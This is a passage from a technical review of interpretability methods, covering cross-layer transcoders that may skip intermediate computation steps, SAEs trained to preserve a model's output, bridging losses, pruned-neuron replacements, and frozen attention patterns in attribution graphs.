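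Common scores for attribution graphs don't penalize skipped steps either. The replacement score, for example, is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features, not error terms. For the same prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, although features supplied about the same share of the influence at each step, 0.80 and 0.78. Path length could explain most of the gap. Raising each share to the average path length in their capital-analogy graphs, 2.3 and 3.7, gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the reported scores. Shorter paths raise the score even when they leave out steps that the model takes.

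### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer decoders favour shortcuts, a CLT trained on a real language model should rely heavily on its earliest layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text, 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. Layer 0 had far more active features than later layers, often over three times as many. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect where GPT-2's activations are complicated.

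A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) should have more active features in early layers even when it works as intended, because one early feature can replace a chain of per-layer ones. So we can't determine from the number of active features whether an early feature represents a concept that persists across layers or a computation that the CLT has skipped.

The pattern also differs between models. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained for the 36-layer Qwen 3 8B, the number of active features peaked at layer 16. In their JumpReLU version, it ranged from 1.35 to 28.49 across layers. That version's penalty depended only on the number of active features, so using more decoder vectors did not increase it. If this were enough to concentrate features in the first layer, most of that CLT's active features should have been there.

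Zhuo and colleagues do see a weaker form of the effect. With their own method, layer 3 received 13.8 active features, almost as many as the 14.4 at layer 16, although layer 3 is much easier to reconstruct. They attribute this to features being able to write to later layers with little penalty. Their selection rule may also contribute, because it ranks features by activation times joint decoder length, which favours features that write to many layers. They didn't train per-layer transcoders for comparison, so the peak in the middle layers could still mask some of the shift.

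A second experiment in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* looked at which layers contribute to the output of Gemma 2 2B. It used existing dictionaries, a publicly released CLT and the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. For each attribution graph, it computed the share of the positive contribution to the top-ranked token that came from features in layers 0 to $n$:

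$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n}\sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}{\sum_{\ell}\sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}.$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive connections from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_k$ is the strength of connection $k$. The share grew roughly linearly with depth for per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1 for the CLT.

The method description gives 60 prompts, divided equally among memorized passages, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet, but the caption of the resulting plot gives 45. Both numbers are small, but the difference between the curves is large. Some of that difference comes from how connections are measured. A connection from a CLT feature combines what the feature writes at all its layers, so if a layer-1 feature writes something at layer 20 that promotes the right token, the effect is attributed to layer 1. The two dictionaries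 also came from different training projects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cross-layer decoders.

A CLT doesn't have to assign every computation to the first layer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a CLT to trace how GPT2-small completes one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", with a later year. The most influential features were often in the later layers, and the feature with the largest direct effect on the answer "18" was in layer 8 of 12.

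### The software license

The strongest case from a real model is Gemma 2 2B's completion of the MIT software license, which it has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. The CLT and the per-layer transcoders give different explanations of how the model makes this prediction.

In the per-layer circuit, two groups of late features combine. One promotes forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar plus some memorized information about the license. In the CLT circuit, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify individual tokens or are active on almost any text. This circuit appears to look up the next word from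 memorized words, and the researchers found no counterpart in it to the present-tense group.

The researchers then checked whether the present-tense features do anything outside the license. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them in the negative direction changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a license the researchers had invented, the same intervention made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely. Because the features affect grammar in new text, they are probably not just part of one memorized passage.

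The case supports the objection without proving it. The experiments show that the model responds to the present-tense direction, but not that it normally reaches "sell" by that route. The paper calls its language-model evidence indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 or Gemma 2. It says the CLT might be right about the license, and the intermediate structure might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. A critic also pointed out that the CLT may just have missed one feature in the middle of the model. Any finite dictionary misses some features, so showing that CLTs systematically miss intermediate steps would take many such cases, preferably with both kinds of dictionary trained on the same data.

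### What counts as a wrong circuit

Some critics think that a skipped step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on inputs outside the training set. One suggested testing the XOR example on numbers other than $+1$ and $-1$. For example, a simple shortcut could use one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the expression true, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ for the combination used above. The sum of the four features equals the real network's $i$ on all 16 training inputs, and also whenever every input lies between $-1$ and 1. But at $a=2$, $b=-1$, $c=d=1$, the real network gives $e=2$ and $i=1$, while the shortcut gives 0. The trained CLT has different features and could fail on other inputs. No one seems to have published such a test of it.

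Even if the CLT matched the network on new inputs, it might not use the same steps. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs, but it matters to a researcher who plans to intervene on an intermediate value. Erasing $e$ from the stream also gives layer 1 an input outside the training set, on which the CLT and the network immediately disagree.

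A one-layer account can be correct. In their crosscoder work, Lindsey and colleagues describe neighbouring layers as "almost parallel branches", because each reads a stream that the previous layer has changed only in part. If two MLPs compute the same feature from the same earlier information, and each contributes part of it, a single CLT feature describes them better than two separate features. In the XOR network, by contrast, the second layer needs the result of the first. In a real model, a researcher could tell the two cases apart by blocking only the information that passes from one layer to the next. If the layers work in parallel, the behaviour should survive, so a failure would mean that the later layer was using an intermediate result.

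The most direct remedy would be to penalize a feature's decoder length at each layer it writes to. Hansen's informal test of this on Qwen 3, described earlier, changed little. It also made decoder lengths vary more, so the constant inside the tanh was harder to set. But the result is stronger evidence against that version of the fix than against the objection, because the tanh still favored features that write to many layers. Applying the tanh to each layer's length before adding would remove this advantage. If Hansen's models resembled the Qwen 3 CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues, there may also have been little concentration in layer 0 to remove. The spread of active features doesn't directly measure whether a CLT has skipped a step.

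Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer limit would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. It would block the longest shortcuts but still allow shorter ones, and would probably reduce accuracy to some extent. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted crosscoder features to a window of neighbouring layers, performance changed steadily with the window's width, and no width gave an especially good balance between accuracy and the resources required. Their dictionaries reconstructed the residual stream instead of MLP outputs, and the researchers didn't test whether a narrower window brought back intermediate steps.

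## Replacement parts trained or chosen to preserve the model's output

Most of the dictionaries described so far learned to copy activations without regard to which directions matter most to the model's predictions. Suppose an MLP outputs the two numbers 10 and 1, and later layers use only the second. Training on squared error would favour a dictionary that returns 10 and 0, with an error of 1, over one that returns 7 and 1, with an error of 9. Yet the first dictionary loses all the information that later layers use, while the second leaves the prediction unchanged.

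One remedy for compounding error is to include the model's prediction in the training loss. Another is to build the replacement from something other than dictionary features, such as the model's own neurons.

### Training on the final prediction

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the prediction itself. They splice the SAE into the frozen model, run the remaining original layers, and compare the result with the original prediction. The loss is

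$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. No term compares the reconstruction with the activation, so the SAE can drop anything that doesn't influence the prediction.

The main tests used SAEs with 46,080 features, trained on the residual stream about halfway through GPT2-small for roughly 400 million tokens. At equal $L_0$, SAEs trained to preserve the model's output added less than 45% as much cross-entropy loss as ordinary ones, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Extra compute alone doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary SAEs hardly improved with a larger dictionary or twice the data.

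The weakness of this loss is that a model can reach the same prediction by a different route. An SAE might, for example, exploit a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues found signs of this. After splicing in an end-to-end SAE, the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE that did equal damage to the loss. They therefore trained a third kind, which adds a penalty for drifting away from the original stream above the spliced layer $\ell$:

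$$\frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \tilde h_k - h_k \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $h_k$ is the original activation at layer $k$, $\tilde h_k$ is the activation with the SAE in place, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The table compares three SAEs with similar added loss.

| What the training loss compares | Active features per token | Features in use | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
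| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The prediction | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The prediction and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE with the extra penalty needs about half as many active features as the ordinary SAE, and in the last layers its activations are about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE's.

All these tests spliced in one SAE and left the later layers original, so they don't measure compounding. An SAE trained only to preserve the model's prediction could make compounding worse. Training favors errors that have little effect on the original later layers, but the same errors may have a larger effect on a dictionary at a later layer. If that dictionary was trained on clean activations, its input will be further from its training data, which would tend to increase the extra error in the recursion. Bushnaq and colleagues' results in a four-layer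 model, described earlier, fit this explanation. The penalty on later activations should reduce the problem.

### A short fine-tuning at the end

End-to-end training takes a lot of computation because every step runs the language model twice and then passes gradients back through it. It also rules out some common ways of reducing computation. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gives the example of six SAEs at a model's middle layer. The additional passes multiply the computation needed to collect activations by 4, running the upper half of the model multiplies it by 2, and no longer sharing one set of activations among the six SAEs multiplies it by 6, for a total increase of up to 48 times.

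Karvonen's alternative is to train an SAE on reconstruction as usual and bring in the prediction only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical budget. The loss for this stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}} ,$$

with $\alpha$ recalculated on every batch and held constant while the gradients are computed. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.5, then $\alpha$ is 400 and both terms equal 200. The total stays on the scale of the original loss, so a sparsity penalty tuned for the first stage still has the right strength in the second.

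On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this stage cut the added loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma, SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active features matched or beat full end-to-end training and took about half as long. SAEs with 20 active features did worse, apparently because 25 million tokens were too few.

Karvonen also compared this stage with adapters in the host model, the approach of Chen and colleagues, and with small linear corrections after the SAE. Each reduced the loss, but combining them helped little more, and even a rank-2 adapter on the SAE gave more than half the benefit. SAEs trained on reconstruction therefore seem to share a simple error that several methods can remove. The shrinkage that Engels and colleagues found may be part of this error, since a linear correction can restore a vector's length.

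With the lower loss, the features became better for some purposes and worse for others. On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, ReLU SAEs improved at matching single features to known concepts and at changing one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, without changing others. They got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

Like Braun and colleagues, Karvonen defines the loss for a single SAE spliced into the model. Fine-tuning the dictionaries of 20 layers separately would therefore train each one with the other 19 layers in their original form, but in a replacement model those layers are replaced too.

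### The bridging loss

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained sparse parts for all layers together. They wanted to know what changes inside a language model when developers fine-tune it to reason at length before answering. Their replacement keeps the attention layers of the fine-tuned model but goes back to the MLPs of the base model, the version before fine-tuning. Beside each base MLP runs a small transcoder, called an adapter, which has to supply the change that fine-tuning made:

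$$\hat y_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}^{\mathrm{base}}_\ell(\tilde x_\ell) + T_\ell(\tilde x_\ell).$$

The input $\tilde x_\ell$ already contains the errors of the adapters in earlier layers, so the adapters learn from distorted inputs, which ordinary transcoders never receive in training.

Parts trained to preserve the final prediction can offset one another's errors. Suppose two original layers add 2 and 3 to some quantity, for a total of 5. Replacements that add 2.5 each give the right total, so a loss on the final output would not show that both are wrong.

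Hu and colleagues address this with a bridging loss, which they take from work on weight-sparse transformers. It switches between the replacement and the original partway through the model. Let $p$ be the original prediction. Let $p^{\,r \to o}_\ell$ be the prediction when the first $\ell$ layers are replacements and the rest are original, and $p^{\,o \to r}_\ell$ the prediction with the order reversed. The two parts of the loss are

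$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\Vert\, p^{\,r \to o}_\ell\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\Vert\, p^{\,o \to r}_\ell\big).$$

In the example, a replaced first layer followed by the original second layer gives 2.5 + 3 = 5.5, and the loss penalizes the difference from 5. For a model with 28 layers, the bridging loss covers 55 of the $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, possible mixtures of replaced and original layers.

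The full objective also penalizes sparsity violations, the divergence of the complete replacement, and the error in the stream after each layer. Penalizing the stream error alone would not be enough, because even a small error can lie in a direction that affects the output, especially in the last few layers, where little computation remains to damp it.

The smaller of the two models tested was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek with 28 layers. With the base MLPs and no adapters, the top-ranked token differed from the original model's on 28.5% of tokens. Adapters averaging 0.1 active features per token reduced this to 13.6%, and adapters averaging 10 reduced it to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the base MLPs directly, without sparsity, reduced it to 8.5%. The remaining disagreement may come largely from the training text, which a different reasoning model wrote.

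The replacement models also generated coherent answers thousands of tokens long. This is a demanding test because each token depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake can affect everything after it. With a second set of adapters, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ closely matched its original accuracy on standard reasoning benchmarks.

To check whether the adapters compensate for one another, Hu and colleagues replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. The KL divergence was always lower than when they replaced every layer, and it fell steadily as they replaced fewer. They conclude that each adapter approximates its own layer. The tests on the first and last layers support this only weakly, because the bridging loss trains the adapters on exactly those mixtures of original and replaced layers. Replacing a single layer in the middle is a better test because the loss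 does not include that mixture.

These results do not show that a bridging loss would preserve the model's output if transcoders replaced all of its MLPs. The adapters represent only what fine-tuning changed, and the base MLPs still compute everything else exactly. Hu and colleagues give a typical $L_0$ of 20 to 200 for reconstructing a whole MLP, compared with 0.1 to 10 for their adapters. Evaluating every term of the loss on a 28-layer model also takes as many layer computations as 27 extra forward passes, so larger models would probably require sampling the switching points.

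### Pruned neurons against transcoders

A replacement part can use the MLP's own neurons instead of learning new directions. Each neuron already reads from the residual stream and writes in a fixed direction, so keeping only the strongest few on each token gives something much like a sparse dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Ameisen and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found neurons worse than transcoders on both reconstruction error and KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B when they set the weaker neurons to zero.

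They then added one trained linear map per layer. If $y^{(k)}_\ell$ is the MLP's output with only the $k$ strongest neurons active, the corrected output is

$$\hat y_\ell = W_\ell\, y^{(k)}_\ell + b_\ell .$$

$W_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix, so the correction changes nothing before training. As mentioned earlier, this map had lower KL divergence than the transcoders but much higher reconstruction error. The KL advantage appeared across the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models compared. A larger number of trained parameters doesn't explain it, because for Gemma 3 4B the map has about 6.6 million parameters per layer, while a transcoder with 262,000 features has about 1.3 billion.

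Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. Their best evidence comes from adding to the neuron replacements a second trained matrix that reads the layer's input directly. This lowered reconstruction error, and in the comparison across models the error fell below the transcoders'. The KL divergence did not improve, which suggests that some of the variance in MLP outputs matters little for predictions. Braun and colleagues had already found a specific case in GPT2-small, a direction of low importance that an ordinary SAE reconstructed faithfully and one of their output-trained SAEs did not.

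The comparison with transcoders is less conclusive because the transcoders do not appear to have been trained the same way. The neuron corrections were trained on a mix of reconstruction error and KL divergence, balanced by Karvonen's method. The transcoders went through the same evaluation, but Shabalin and Piotrowski mention no KL training for them, and the recipes they give for their own transcoders include no KL term. Karvonen's results suggest that this difference matters, since a short KL fine-tuning and a small linear correction each reduced the loss of SAEs substantially, and the map $W_\ell$ combines the two ideas. A fair test would put the same map after each transcoder and train it in the same way. Without that test, the lower KL could be due to the neurons, the training or both.

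Average KL divergence can also miss functions that the model rarely uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features and neurons that respond to 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security". For each pair, they picked the best feature and the best neuron, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. If a model does use such pairs as units, a replacement could fail to reproduce most of them and barely raise the average KL divergence, because each pair is rare.

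In later layers, over half of the active transcoder features closely match a single neuron in what they read and write. Most of the other features depend on the random starting point of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in this starting point, and even with a million features per transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close counterpart in the other. This is a reason to doubt that the remaining features are units the model uses. Their combined output may still matter, because different sets of features can add up to the same vector.

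### How many neurons a model needs

Pruning can work without correction if researchers keep more neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Goodfire, November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the language-modelling loss by 2.9%.

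Unlike the dictionary experiments described earlier, this wide, uncorrected replacement does little damage. One reason may be that the remaining neurons keep their original weights. They respond to a distorted input as they would in the original model, so extra error arises mainly when a distortion changes which neurons are among the strongest. The other reason is that the replacement is much less sparse. The pruned model keeps 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and leaves intact a further expert that runs on every token (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*).

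The same post, by a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, repeats the measurement on 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The 27-billion-parameter model has 21,504 neurons in each of its 62 layers, so 21.5% is an average of about 4,600 per layer. A public transcoder for that model has about 41 active features in a layer two thirds of the way up, though it does not have to meet the same limit on loss.

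The findings on neurons are therefore compatible. Ameisen and colleagues found that uncorrected neurons do badly at the sparsity of a typical transcoder. A trained map can make them accurate at that sparsity, but without one, many more neurons must be active. Tracing circuits by hand is practical with dozens of active units per layer but not with thousands, unless software can do most of the interpretation.

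Neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers thought. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the Gospel writer.

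### Skip transcoders and mixtures of linear transforms

Two other designs keep the usual target, the MLP's output, but change the structure of the replacement to address a limit caused by sparsity. As long as the same features stay active, a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions of its input. The original MLP can respond to changes in many more directions, and any mismatch between their responses adds error.

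A skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, define it as

$$\hat y = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

The map captures the part of the MLP that is roughly the same linear function on every token, and the features describe the rest. Training uses squared error alone. The table gives the percentage increase in cross-entropy loss with 32 active features.

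| Model | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

The features scored as well as an ordinary transcoder's on automated interpretability tests. But the skip map is dense. Influence is easy to trace through the map because it is linear, but its contribution doesn't divide into a few readable pieces.

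A mixture of linear transforms goes further and replaces features with small matrices that switch on and off. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, use

$$\hat y = \sum_t \varphi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x ,$$

where the direction $e_t$ and threshold $b_t$ determine when transform $t$ is active, and $U_t V_t$ is a matrix of limited rank. A transcoder feature always writes the same direction. A transform writes a direction that depends on the input, so one transform might carry many countries to their capitals, where a transcoder would need a feature for each.

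On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, these mixtures had much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and the same $L_0$. The smallest mixtures beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Comparing at equal $L_0$ favors the mixtures, though, because one active transform can have a rank of up to 512, while an active feature has a rank of 1. In the 18-layer model from the circuit-tracing work, the mixtures also matched the MLP's response to tiny input changes more closely than transcoders did. That should reduce extra error, but the published results cover only single layers and don't test this.

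### When parts compensate for one another

Preserving the output can conflict with describing each layer. A neuron that writes the direction $d_i$ in the original model writes $W_\ell d_i$ after the correction. This would be harmless if the map $W_\ell$ only undid the effects of pruning in its own layer. But the map can also lower the KL loss by cancelling errors made elsewhere, and then $W_\ell d_i$ contains something the original neuron never contributes. A researcher tracing the neuron's influence through the corrected model could find a connection that the original model lacks.

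There may also be many ways to preserve the same output. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output learned different features when they started from different random values. If two sets of features preserve the output equally well, a researcher can't tell from the output alone which set describes the model.

Keeping a reconstruction term in the loss limits this freedom, and it doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Karvonen got a lower loss from the mixture of squared error and KL divergence than from KL divergence alone. Researchers can also test for compensation by putting each part into the original model alone. If the parts work much better together than their separate results would suggest, they probably depend on one another's errors. This test would help show how much of the corrected neurons' low KL divergence comes from describing the MLPs.

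### The change of priorities in December 2026

Replacing every MLP with readable parts was part of a larger effort to explain a whole model as a set of interpretable components. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from this effort over the past year. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output reveals less, and investigators increasingly need to know why a model misbehaved. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address directly.

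A monitor that reads activations at one layer avoids compounding error because it leaves the model's computation unchanged. Compounding error still affects investigations that trace the cause of a decision through many replaced layers.

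## Freezing attention patterns and normalization denominators

Transcoders replace only the MLPs, so attention and normalization remain in the replacement model, and both respond nonlinearly to errors in the residual stream. Researchers can make both linear on a given prompt by recording the attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original model's run and reusing them when the replacement runs on the same prompt. Errors then can't grow by changing the patterns or denominators, but the resulting circuit doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.

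### Where a head reads and what it moves

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, split the work of an attention head into two parts. The attention pattern determines which positions the head reads from, and a fixed matrix determines what it takes from them and how it writes the result. With $u_s$ for the normalized stream at position $s$, the head's output at position $t$ is

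$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, u_s .$$

The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices and is the same on every prompt. The weights $A_{t,s}$ depend on the prompt:

$$S_{t,s} = u_t^\top W_{QK}\, u_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{S_{t,s}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{S_{t,r}}} .$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. The stream affects the output through the query, the keys and the content that the head moves. If the attention weights are constants, only the content can change the output, which is then a linear function of that content.

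Elhage and colleagues describe freezing as running the model twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and in the second run the heads use the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the small models they studied, which had no MLPs and whose normalization they ignored, freezing the patterns made the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

The same method works for normalization. If the model divides by the denominator recorded in the original run, instead of one computed from the distorted stream, normalization becomes multiplication by a constant. LayerNorm, a common version, also subtracts the mean of the entries, but that step is already linear.

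### A two-token example

Suppose the stream at each position has two entries. One head computes its attention pattern from the first entry and moves only the second entry between positions. The stream is (1.0, 5.0) at the earlier position and (0.5, 1.0) at the current one. The example omits normalization to keep the arithmetic short.

The head's query is 4, which is eight times the first entry at the current position. Its keys are the first entries, 1.0 and 0.5, so the scores are 4 and 2 and the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The head moves $0.88 \times 5.0 + 0.12 \times 1.0$, or about 4.52.

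Now suppose a transcoder at an earlier layer makes an error of 0.3, which lowers the first entry at the earlier position to 0.7. The error is only about 6% of the length of the stream there, but it lowers the first score from 4 to 2.8. The weights become 0.69 and 0.31, and the head moves 3.76 instead of 4.52. This output error of 0.76 is about two and a half times the original error. With the pattern frozen, the output stays at 4.52, because the head does not move the first entry.

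| Stream at the earlier position | Output, pattern recomputed | Output, pattern frozen |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 5.0), no error | 4.52 | 4.52 |
| (0.7, 5.0) | 3.76 | 4.52 |
| (1.0, 4.7) | 4.26 | 4.26 |

The last row shows an error of the same size in the content that the head moves. Freezing makes no difference there.

Freezing can also prevent the model from correcting errors. Normalization cancels an error that only changes the length of the residual stream vector, but a frozen denominator leaves that error in place. A head that would have shifted its attention to compensate for an error can no longer do so. Freezing therefore limits how errors can spread, but it does not guarantee a smaller total error.

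### What freezing does to the error

In the error recursion, freezing makes attention and normalization act on an incoming error as a fixed linear map, so doubling the error doubles its effect.

A replacement model with frozen patterns and no error terms still differs from the original because freezing does not make the dictionaries more accurate. If a transcoder misses a third of its MLP's output, that third is still absent from the residual stream, and the frozen heads carry the resulting error to other positions.

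It is unclear how much freezing alone would reduce the damage. In the Anthropic and FLUX experiments described earlier, attention and normalization ran as usual on the distorted stream, and no one seems to have published the same tests with both frozen. Comparing the two setups would show how much of the damage passes through these operations, but the comparison would favour the frozen model, because its attention patterns come from an error-free run and may already contain part of the answer.

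With error terms, the replacement model matches the original exactly on the unperturbed prompt even without freezing. The error terms restore the original residual stream, so every head computes its original pattern. Freezing still makes influence between features linear, and it affects how the model responds when a researcher changes a feature.

### Linear attribution

Without freezing, there is no unique way to divide credit for an attention head's output between features. Suppose feature A raises the head's weight on some token from 0.1 to 0.9, and feature B supplies all the content at that token, with a strength of 5. Together they produce an output of 4.5. Removing A lowers the output by 4.0 and removing B lowers it by 4.5, so the effects sum to 8.5, almost twice the output. With the weight frozen at 0.9, B gets credit for the full 4.5 and A gets none. The contributions now sum to the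 output, but only because the method leaves out A's effect on attention.

Ameisen and colleagues use this simplification to define the connections in their attribution graphs. Let feature $s$ sit at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, with activation $z_s$, and let it write the direction $d_s^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. Let feature $t$ read the direction $e_t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$ is

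$$\mathrm{Edge}(s,t) = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^\top J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, e_t .$$

The sum covers all the layers where a cross-layer feature writes before $t$ reads. A per-layer transcoder feature writes at only one layer, so its sum has a single term.

The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the original model's Jacobian between the two places, computed with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. The stop-gradients treat these quantities as constants when calculating derivatives. At each step of a path, the remaining influence either stays in the residual stream at the same position or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and by $W_{OV}$. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the sum over all such paths.

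For example, suppose a feature with an activation of 3 reaches a later feature through two heads at different layers. The heads have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.4, and after each head's $W_{OV}$ the dot products with the later feature's reading direction are 0.5 and −0.25. If there are no other paths, the edge weight is

$$3\,(0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.25) = 1.05 .$$

The later feature's pre-activation is the sum of all its incoming edges, including those from input tokens and error terms. This linearity extends only to the pre-activation, because the feature's threshold still determines whether the feature is active. Influence that passes through a third feature appears in the graph as two consecutive edges.

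### When the pattern contains the answer

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. They also found many prompts for which freezing attention patterns makes the graph "essentially useless".

One example is a simple case of induction, in which a model continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it. The prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from features on the earlier "Sally" token directly to the output "Sally". These edges correctly show where the name came from, but not why the model attended to that token.

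Earlier research on small models suggests how this could work. One head copies information about "Aunt" to the next position, where "Sally" is. A later head, called an induction head, attends to the position after an earlier "Aunt" and copies the name "Sally" from it. The information about "Aunt" contributes by raising the later head's attention score for that position. The graph treats that head's attention pattern as given, so it contains no edge for this effect.

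The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The model answers correctly, and the graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph leaves out the task itself, choosing 1945 over 1776 and 1865, because the frozen attention patterns already point to option B. In a separate search, Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer.

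A graph can also understate a word's influence without failing completely. When the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the graph shows "National" having little effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. Their perturbation experiments cannot check this, because they also keep the attention patterns fixed.

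### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

An attention score is a product of two streams, so a researcher can expand it into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with SAEs on the residual stream. Leaving out constant terms, each stream is a sum of features plus a reconstruction error $\epsilon$, and the score becomes

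$$S_{t,s} = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{t} z_j^{s}\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms containing } \epsilon_t \text{ or } \epsilon_s .$$

With 50 active features at each position, this gives 2,500 pairs, which the researcher can rank by size.

In the Aunt Sally example, the pairs suggest that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally" in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They attribute the difference to other heads normally compensating by attending to "Sally", which freezing prevents.

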